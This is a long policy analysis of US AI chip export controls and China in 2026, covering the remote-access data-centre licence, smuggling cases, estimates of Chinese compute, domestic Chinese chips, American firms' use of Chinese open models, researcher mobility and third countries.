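**The data-centre licence** applies when a supplier knows that chips sent abroad will provide "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the definition of significant, which is more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. Dividing by each chip's TPP shows how many chips that takes:

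| Chip | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| A100 | 2,404 |
| H200 | 758 |
| B200 | 334 |

ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s would total 108 times the threshold. But a smaller company or a university could still do a great deal below it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which had a combined TPP of about 32 million, in 2.788 million chip-hours, or about two months. A developer that rented 757 equally powerful chips, just under the limit, could repeat the run in about five months. Moonshot could hardly train a model as large as Kimi K3 that way.

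A customer might also try to rent just under 12 million TPP at each of several sites. The rule adds up the TPP of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as if they were one, but counts other sites separately. A training run is difficult to split between sites because its chips constantly exchange results. Serving a finished model is much easier to split, since each site can hold its own copy and answer different customers. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more than everyday use.

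The licence requirement still applies after a chip is sold. A Malaysian operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Alibaba needs a licence for the rental, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so on paper a foreign operator that wants B200s to serve a Chinese customer gets a more favourable review than a Chinese company that wants the same chips for itself.

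The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. The exemption is presumably valuable to ByteDance, but it will be hard to enforce because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model. Data centres inside the United States also appear to fall outside the rule, since their chips are never exported. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access directly.

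**The country licence** is required for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the customer has no link to China. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to Stan. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption doesn't cover the data-centre licence, which is still required to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company.

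Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Two Singapore ministries responded that they "do not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). The ministries were also asking companies how much the rule would hurt them.

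A January 2025 rule required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip was an upper-tier AI chip unless, for example, an approved designer vouched for its performance or the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule removes some of these exceptions for designers in countries where the chips need a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chips made in Taiwan under another company's name.

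The AI Diffusion Rule is formally no longer in effect. It would have limited most countries to about 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) over three years, or roughly 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration has replaced that global system with a list of five countries and a test based on who a data centre's customers are. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the United States can still control chips that never enter the country.

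The law firm also thinks BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. If BIS acts on those assertions, data centre operators could face penalties for deals they believed the 2009 opinion allowed.

### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Although renting controlled chips was lawful, moving them into China without a licence was always illegal. Smugglers usually buy the chips through a company in a third country, give the seller a false destination and then send them to China. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, in which workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The same day, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China.

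In a larger case in March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two other people with helping to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

The Megaspeed case may be larger still. The Singapore company bought huge numbers of Nvidia chips and rented computing to Chinese customers. Alice Huang, a former executive, reportedly helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Information put sales to China at more than $7 billion. At $35,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 200,000 chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion, and nobody has proved the allegation in court.

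Megaspeed could have rented chips in its data centres to Chinese companies, which was probably legal at the time, or sent chips to China, which was not. The case is hard to classify because outsiders can't tell from sales figures alone how many chips were rented out and how many went to China.

The affair affected American policy. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with Alice Huang the week before the November rule. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that his exit heightened concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. But the Commerce Department had long been working on the rule, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule would help officials answer their critics.

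Estimates of total smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI later estimated the total to the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the allegations in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases are right, the lowest figures are hard to believe.

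Even the middle estimates of smuggling are large compared with lawful sales. If all 140,000 chips were H100s, their combined TPP would be 2.2 billion. The total for a million H20s, roughly what analysts expected Nvidia to ship in 2024, would be 2.4 billion. On that assumption, smugglers brought in almost as much raw processing power as Nvidia sold openly, though TPP understates how well the H20 runs models because the chip has fast memory.

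### How much compute China has

A Federal Reserve analysis put China's share of the world's high-end AI compute at 14% and the United States' share at 74%, close to Epoch AI's early 2025 figures of 15% and 75%. Epoch AI had counted known clusters of chips, which it estimated made up only 10% to 20% of the world's total. Chinese owners have good reasons to hide clusters of smuggled chips, so China's true share may be higher.

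These figures also count chips by location, so a B200 in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's total even if ByteDance uses it full-time. The number of chips Chinese developers control or rent anywhere would be a better measure of what they can train, but nobody outside the industry has the contracts needed to calculate it.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that opposed the H200 decision, estimated in late 2025 that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute from new chips as China in 2026 without exports or smuggling. With H200 exports, the advantage could fall to about 7 times, or almost disappear if China bought very heavily. China has not bought heavily, so the larger ratios are probably closer to what happened with lawful sales, but smuggling and renting would reduce them.

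### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

If the controls work, Chinese developers should pay more for chips, run fewer experiments and have trouble serving customers. They could still release an excellent model now and then, since a company can concentrate its chips on one training run. If the controls don't work, chips should be about as easy to get in China as elsewhere, and developers should complain about something other than compute. A strong Chinese model is possible in either case, so Kimi K3 and R1 have done little to settle whether the controls work.

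Prices are a better test of whether the controls have made chips scarce in China. In September 2024, the Financial Times found small Chinese cloud companies renting a server with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States. Such low prices don't fit a severe shortage, but the A100 was four years old and China had overbuilt data centres that few customers wanted. In July 2025, the same newspaper reported that Chinese dealers were selling servers with eight banned B200s at about 50% above the American price. Buyers would not pay that if they had an easy alternative. The premium suggests that the controls made the best chips much more expensive in China rather than unavailable.

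Chinese developers' statements also point to a real constraint on computing power. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba's team used most of its own to meet customers' demands. Tencent said in November 2025 that its spending for the year would be lower than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. In early 2026, Z.AI limited new subscriptions to its coding service because it lacked computing power.

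Chinese developers' reports of chip shortages are imperfect evidence that the controls slowed them, because a developer that is behind has good reason to blame chips, and American companies ran short of computing too. But a Chinese company has little to gain from inventing a shortage, since shortages also drive away customers and investors. Tencent's statement is especially persuasive because the company had the money for chips and didn't spend it.

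The strongest evidence against the controls is that the capability gap has remained small. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew four to five times a year. At that rate, Kimi K2 Thinking, with about a sixteenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute, was roughly two years behind in compute, but its score was only about seven months behind. Critics can fairly conclude that a large compute deficit causes only a modest delay. Supporters can reply that a seven-month lead is valuable, and that without the controls there might be no gap at all.

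The past four years are a poor test of whether chip controls can slow Chinese developers. Chinese companies bought H800s lawfully until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025. They rented Blackwells until November 2026, and smugglers supplied more chips. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who supports the controls, welcomed the November rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". If he is right, the controls were much weaker than they looked, and strong Chinese models from those years don't show that tight controls would fail. American officials have alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on banned Blackwells. If they did, their latest models are better evidence of how well the controls were enforced than of how much the chips matter.

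But that defence could excuse any result, because supporters can credit the controls whenever China falls behind and blame loopholes whenever it catches up. Even if the controls would work with perfect enforcement, the United States doesn't enforce them perfectly. As recently as 2025, BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

China's own decisions also make the effect of US controls harder to judge. Its regulators turned away the H20 and its companies ordered few H200s, so Chinese developers had less compute than US rules allowed. Beijing therefore caused some of the shortage that developers have described since the summer of 2025. It is unclear how much, because regulators might have welcomed the chips if they had never feared losing access to them.

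The November rule should provide the best test so far of whether chip controls slow Chinese developers. Moonshot has said that losing all its overseas computing would stretch the interval between its major models from six months to a year or more. Existing rentals need licences by 17 February 2027. If BIS refuses most of these licences and Moonshot's next major model still arrives on its usual schedule, either rented chips mattered less than Moonshot said or the company found other chips. A long delay would suggest that the controls work, though better defences against distillation could also cause one.

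## Whether separate national AI ecosystems are forming

An AI industry needs chips, software, models, capital, skilled people and customers. The United States and China would have fully separate ecosystems if each could get all of these without the other. A developer in Beijing, for example, would train a frontier model on chips designed and made in China, using Chinese software, without American investors or training data generated by American models such as Claude. An American company would build its products without Chinese open-weight models or researchers from Chinese universities.

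Neither the United States nor China is close to having a separate AI ecosystem. Separation has gone furthest in chip sales, where Nvidia no longer expects any data-centre computing revenue from China. Yet leading Chinese developers still seem to train their best models on Nvidia's chips, and American companies have built popular products on Chinese models. Losing access to American chips also doesn't make China self-sufficient, because developers that can't buy Nvidia's B200 or an equally good substitute are left short of compute.

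### Chinese chips and who makes them

The research firm IDC counts shipments of AI chips to Chinese data centres. Reuters saw its report for the first half of 2026, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Supplier | Share of shipments | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
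| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| All others | 19% | about 380,000 |

The approximate numbers are calculated from the shares and a total of about two million chips. A year earlier, Nvidia had shipped about 1.2 million chips and Huawei just over 300,000. The five Chinese companies in the table now have a combined 47% of the market. IDC tracks six more, so Chinese suppliers together probably have a majority, as *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July.

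IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 678,000 chips, or whether they included banned chips such as the B200, according to ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia had sold almost no H20s since mid-2025, and in May 2026 it said that the H200 had not yet brought in any revenue in China, so the chips could be weaker cards that need no licence, old stock or smuggled chips. If many were smuggled B200s, China depends on Nvidia for much more of its computing power than the company's 34% market share suggests.

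Counting chips also overstates Huawei's position, because its chips are weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei says its 910C performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is equivalent to 12,800 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the American export rules, compared with 36,000 for Nvidia's B200. Even if all 572,000 of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, their raw processing power would equal that of about 203,000 B200s. A single data centre can use more than 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

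Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that the system had about 1.7 times the processing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack but used almost four times as much electricity. China has enough cheap power to tolerate this, but the system also needs a lot of chips, which China has trouble making.

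The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and exposes some layers several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips were usable, up from 20% a year earlier. Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine by early 2025, but that it had not produced a working chip by that December. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips.

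AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of it. The United States restricted sales of it to China in December 2024, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT was still learning to produce it in 2025.

Some of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts. Bloomberg reported that the research firm TechInsights took apart several Huawei 910C chips in 2025 and found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. American officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei had obtained more than two million processors from TSMC through intermediaries. Each 910C contains two processors, so that was enough for about a million 910Cs.

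This stockpile may explain a gap between two estimates. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but IDC counts over 300,000 shipped in the first half. Kessler was estimating new production, whereas Huawei could also ship chips made from its stock. But Huawei's shipments kept rising in 2026, well after TSMC had cut off the supply, which suggests that Chinese factories have improved faster than Kessler expected.

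### China's limits on Nvidia purchases

For about a year, the Chinese government has done as much as the American one to keep Nvidia out of China. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in Nvidia's H20 chip. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips.

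The government treated the H200 in the same way, even after the United States agreed to sell it. The Straits Times reported that officials feared large imports of American chips would hold back the domestic industry, and that they also cited cybersecurity. Both reasons may be sincere, but only the first explains why officials later relaxed the rules when compute ran short.

In July 2026, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply to buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Applicants had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). They could use the H200s only to train models and had to run the finished models on Chinese chips, according to *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026). The policy leaves Huawei the larger and easier market, which is running models, and gives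 Chinese developers some help with training, which Huawei's chips do badly.

ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s by August, according to Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. The two deliveries together made up about 1% of the chips shipped in China in the first half of the year, but they were still useful for training, since each had nearly five times the processing power of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that the American licences were thought to cover up to 100,000 chips per company, but that most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China.

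Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then told investors on 17 November that the company would no longer ship its licensed H200-generation chips to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia forecast $130 billion in sales for the next quarter, with no data-centre computing revenue from China (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)).

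### Software, and which models use Chinese chips

Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, an American open-source framework that Chinese developers use too. PyTorch uses lower-level software to run each operation on a particular chip. For Nvidia's chips that software is CUDA. Huawei's replacement is CANN, which the company promised in August 2025 to make open source. Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore. Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers have their own software.

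Frontier developers write special code for each kind of chip to speed up the slowest operations, so switching chips means rewriting that code, even though the same PyTorch program can in principle run on different chips. Switching is harder in China, which has eleven or more chip suppliers, because code tuned for Huawei's chips won't run well on Cambricon's.

Running a finished model is easier than training one, because a single fault during training can stop thousands of chips. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, code for running it on Huawei and Cambricon chips was available the same day.

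The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips after it released R1. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on the chips. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model.

Large models can be trained on Chinese chips, though. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend processors in 2025. In January 2026 Z.AI released an image generator, GLM-Image, and said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei hardware with MindSpore. The speech company iFlytek and the state-owned operator China Telecom have also trained language models on Huawei's chips.

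Most of these developers had an unusual reason to train on Huawei's chips. Huawei was promoting its own product. Z.AI and iFlytek are on the American Entity List and can't lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips, and China Telecom is state-owned. Developers with more choice mostly stayed with Nvidia, including DeepSeek and Moonshot if American allegations that they used banned Blackwell chips are right. A better sign of separation would be a leading private developer choosing Huawei's chips to train its flagship model while it could still get Nvidia's.

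### Models cross the border in both directions

Both American providers and the Chinese government have closed the Chinese market to American AI services. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, and Chinese companies immediately offered OpenAI's customers discounts to switch. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than half owned by Chinese interests, wherever it operates. China requires companies to register chatbots with the government before offering them to the public. Apple, which uses OpenAI's models on iPhones elsewhere, chose Alibaba as its partner for AI features in China.

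These blocks do little to stop the exchange of models themselves. Chinese developers still train on American models' answers, with or without permission. American firms also sell them training data. A congressional report, citing Forbes, put those sales at about $500 million a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Model weights also move from China to other countries. In *Two Loops*, the policy analyst Luong (2026) found that developers had made over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. China blocks the site, but Chinese companies publish on it to reach foreign users. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, has agreed to buy it.

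The report that cited Forbes came out on 20 November 2026. In it, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China gave the most detailed account so far of how American companies use these models. They studied three companies as examples:

- **Airbnb** runs modified Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap", as Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* recalled.
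- **DoorDash** had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
- **Anysphere**, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use Chinese models. The committees looked at downloads instead and found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the past year. In the most recent independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

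Downloads are a rough measure, because automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times and many people try a model only once. An earlier figure, from April 2026, needs even more care. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar announce joint investigation into national security risks* (2026) said that Chinese models had reportedly grown from 1% to 30% of "global AI workloads" in about a year. Those numbers closely match a 2025 study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models. Chinese open models reached nearly 30% there in some weeks but averaged about 13% over the year, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users worldwide.

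The committees' two Republican chairmen compare the situation to what happened with Huawei's telephone network equipment. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models could be worse, because a company can rename a model, modify it and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from.

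DoorDash's evidence suggests the comparison is weak. The company said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that the hardest case might take six months. That would be inconvenient, but far cheaper than replacing equipment on cell towers across rural America. Copies that companies already have keep working, so companies depend on Chinese developers mainly for future versions. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

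The security argument is stronger. A model's flaws are harder to find than an ordinary program's, because nobody can read its behaviour from the weights. The committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A company that runs such a model on its own servers keeps its customers' data from going straight to China, but this doesn't make the model's code more secure.

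The report makes twelve recommendations, including supporting American open-weight models and requiring disclosure of which models a product contains. It also recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. A separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the dangers of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). When the committees first questioned DoorDash, Chinese experts said such actions were political and would raise costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

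The committee on China announced the report under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said he hoped Chinese developers would get "addicted" to American chips. Both governments evidently think that supplying technology gives a country power over the country that uses it, and each is trying to avoid being the user.

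### Researchers

Many of the people who build American models grew up in China, and both governments have made it harder for them to move. In early 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, The Wall Street Journal reported. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports to the company. Travel limits on the founders of Manus also became a means of undoing the company's sale.

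Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas. China introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers the next month. The separation was sharpest in chipmaking. The October 2022 rules stopped American citizens and residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and some had to choose between their jobs and their right to live in America.

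More of the best AI researchers now work in China. MacroPolo, then a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth, the share working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. The chip controls came into force after the conference had chosen its 2022 papers, so they can't explain this change. Chinese universities were expanding their AI courses, and Chinese technology companies could pay well.

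Chinese researchers who had already settled in America mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. Some prominent researchers did leave, including Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent in 2025. But China gains more from researchers who never leave. A Hoover Institution study of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had studied and worked only in China.

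American and Chinese researchers still write papers together. WIRED analysed the papers at NeurIPS in 2025 and found that 141 of 5,290 had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. That is just under 3%, about the same as the year before. The share is small, but it would have fallen if cooperation had collapsed. Published papers are also open to anyone, so researchers in both countries can read about a new training method on the same day, even if they don't work together.

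### Did the controls create China's drive for self-sufficiency?

Critics of the chip controls, including Nvidia, say the controls forced China to build its own industry. Supporters say China would have done so anyway. China's policy of building its own industry did begin before the controls. It published a national plan for chips in 2014. Its Made in China 2025 programme followed a year later, with a goal of making 70% of certain basic components and materials at home by 2025. In 2017 the government said it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

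The spending evidence is less clear. China's main state chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has raised money in three rounds, about five years apart:

| Round | Capital (yuan) | American measures by then | Share of that year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion | No broad chip controls | 0.22% |
| 2019 | 204 billion | Sanctions on the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei | 0.21% |
| 2024 | 344 billion | The AI chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | 0.25% |

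The Big Fund's third round, in 2024, was 68% larger than its second, which was 47% larger than its first, in 2014, so growth sped up after October 2022. But China's economy was growing too, and relative to GDP the third round was only about a fifth larger than the first, which came before any of these controls existed. The Big Fund is also only one source of money, and local governments and state banks have spent heavily as well.

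China's spending on chipmaking machines changed more sharply, rising from $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Some of that was stockpiling by companies that expected tighter rules, and most of the money went to foreign suppliers. The increase is good evidence that the controls made Chinese factories hurry to buy equipment, but weaker evidence that China was becoming self-sufficient.

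Comparing the years just before and after October 2022 also misses much of the effect of earlier American pressure. The United States had nearly destroyed ZTE with an export ban in 2018 and had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so anyone planning China's chip industry in 2021 already had good reason to distrust American suppliers.

Economists have studied the effects of such bans on American companies more closely than the effects on Chinese chipmakers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, compared American companies whose Chinese customers were added to BIS's restricted lists with similar companies that had not supplied those customers, before and after each listing. The affected suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that were not on any list. They lost about 2.5% of their stock market value,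 or $130 billion in total, and didn't make up for it with new customers in the United States or friendly countries.

This fits the critics' argument, because a Chinese company that loses its American supplier has to buy from someone else. But the study measures effects on the American side, so it can't show how much faster Huawei improved as a result, and the listings it studies cover many industries besides AI. A more direct study would test whether Chinese production grew faster for the types of chip the controls covered than for the types they didn't.

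The controls probably mattered most for their effect on customers. Officials had wanted companies to use Chinese chips for years, but Alibaba and Tencent bought Nvidia's because they were better. According to Jensen Huang, Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). So seven years of targets and a very large state fund had hardly affected what Chinese AI companies bought. Once the best American chips were banned and the next best could be banned at any time, it made sense to buy a worse Chinese chip with a reliable supply.

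When the United States relaxed the controls and Nvidia's H200 became available in early 2026, Chinese officials stopped most companies from returning to Nvidia. This is evidence that the controls were not the only reason to buy Chinese chips. By then, China's policy of favoring domestic chips no longer depended on American restrictions, if it ever had. The controls most likely sped up an existing drive toward domestic chips, mainly by giving Huawei customers it had failed to win. Removing the controls now would therefore probably not bring back Nvidia's old market.

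### Countries that want to buy from both

Most governments would prefer not to choose between American and Chinese technology. Because American chips are better and Chinese models are cheaper, the obvious plan is to run Chinese models on American chips. Singapore's national AI programme did something close to this in November 2025, when it released a version of its Southeast Asian language model, Sea-Lion, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used models from Meta and Google. The United Arab Emirates also built its K2 Think reasoning model on Qwen, and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras.

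Buying chips from both sides is much harder. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American export controls, because the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology without a licence. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would use thousands of the chips in a national AI system. The government withdrew the statement within about a day.

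China also has few chips to export. In 2025 Huawei offered potential customers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only a few thousand older chips, and none had agreed to a deal when Bloomberg reported the offers that July. Two million chips went into Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, and developers there still wanted more. A country that relied entirely on Chinese AI would have trouble getting enough hardware.

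The November 2026 rule on remote access made the choice more pressing for Singapore and Malaysia, since both now need American licences for chips that their own companies want. Neither government has threatened to buy from China instead. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said it could help set a standard for trusted data centres (AsiaOne, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*, 2026). Singapore had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, in December 2025, but was still included on the list of countries needing licences.

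Malaysia has more to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government has told operators to comply, and since July 2025 it has required companies to give 30 days' notice before re-exporting American AI chips. Data centres that relied on Chinese tenants will need new customers or American licences. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's boom. That is probably too gloomy, because American cloud companies, which are among the biggest investors, are exempt from the new country licence.

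**European** governments want more computing capacity of their own. The European Commission's original plan, from February 2025, was a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. These would give European developers an alternative to renting from American cloud companies, but Nvidia would still be the most likely supplier of the chips. Europe also has some leverage through ASML, whose machines every advanced chip factory needs. It has used that leverage in support of the United States, restricting ASML's sales to China partly under American pressure.

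European officials have treated Chinese models more cautiously than Singapore has. Italy blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 because the company would not adequately explain how it used people's data. The order doesn't stop an Italian company from downloading the model's weights and running them on a server in Milan, without sending any data to China.

The United States also wants to sell other countries complete AI systems. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the **American AI Exports Program**. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and the government supports those it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The program aims to get allies to standardise on American technology before Chinese companies can offer a full alternative.

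Buyers of American AI hardware may have to give up ties to China. The Emirati company G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. This exchange may suit a rich country that wants the best hardware quickly.

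A poorer country may see it differently. It could run a free Chinese model on rented chips for much less than the price of an American package, and keep the model whatever happened later. The American package comes with better hardware and support, but the US government can change the terms. In November, chips that Singapore and Malaysia had been able to buy freely began to need a licence three days after BIS announced the rule.
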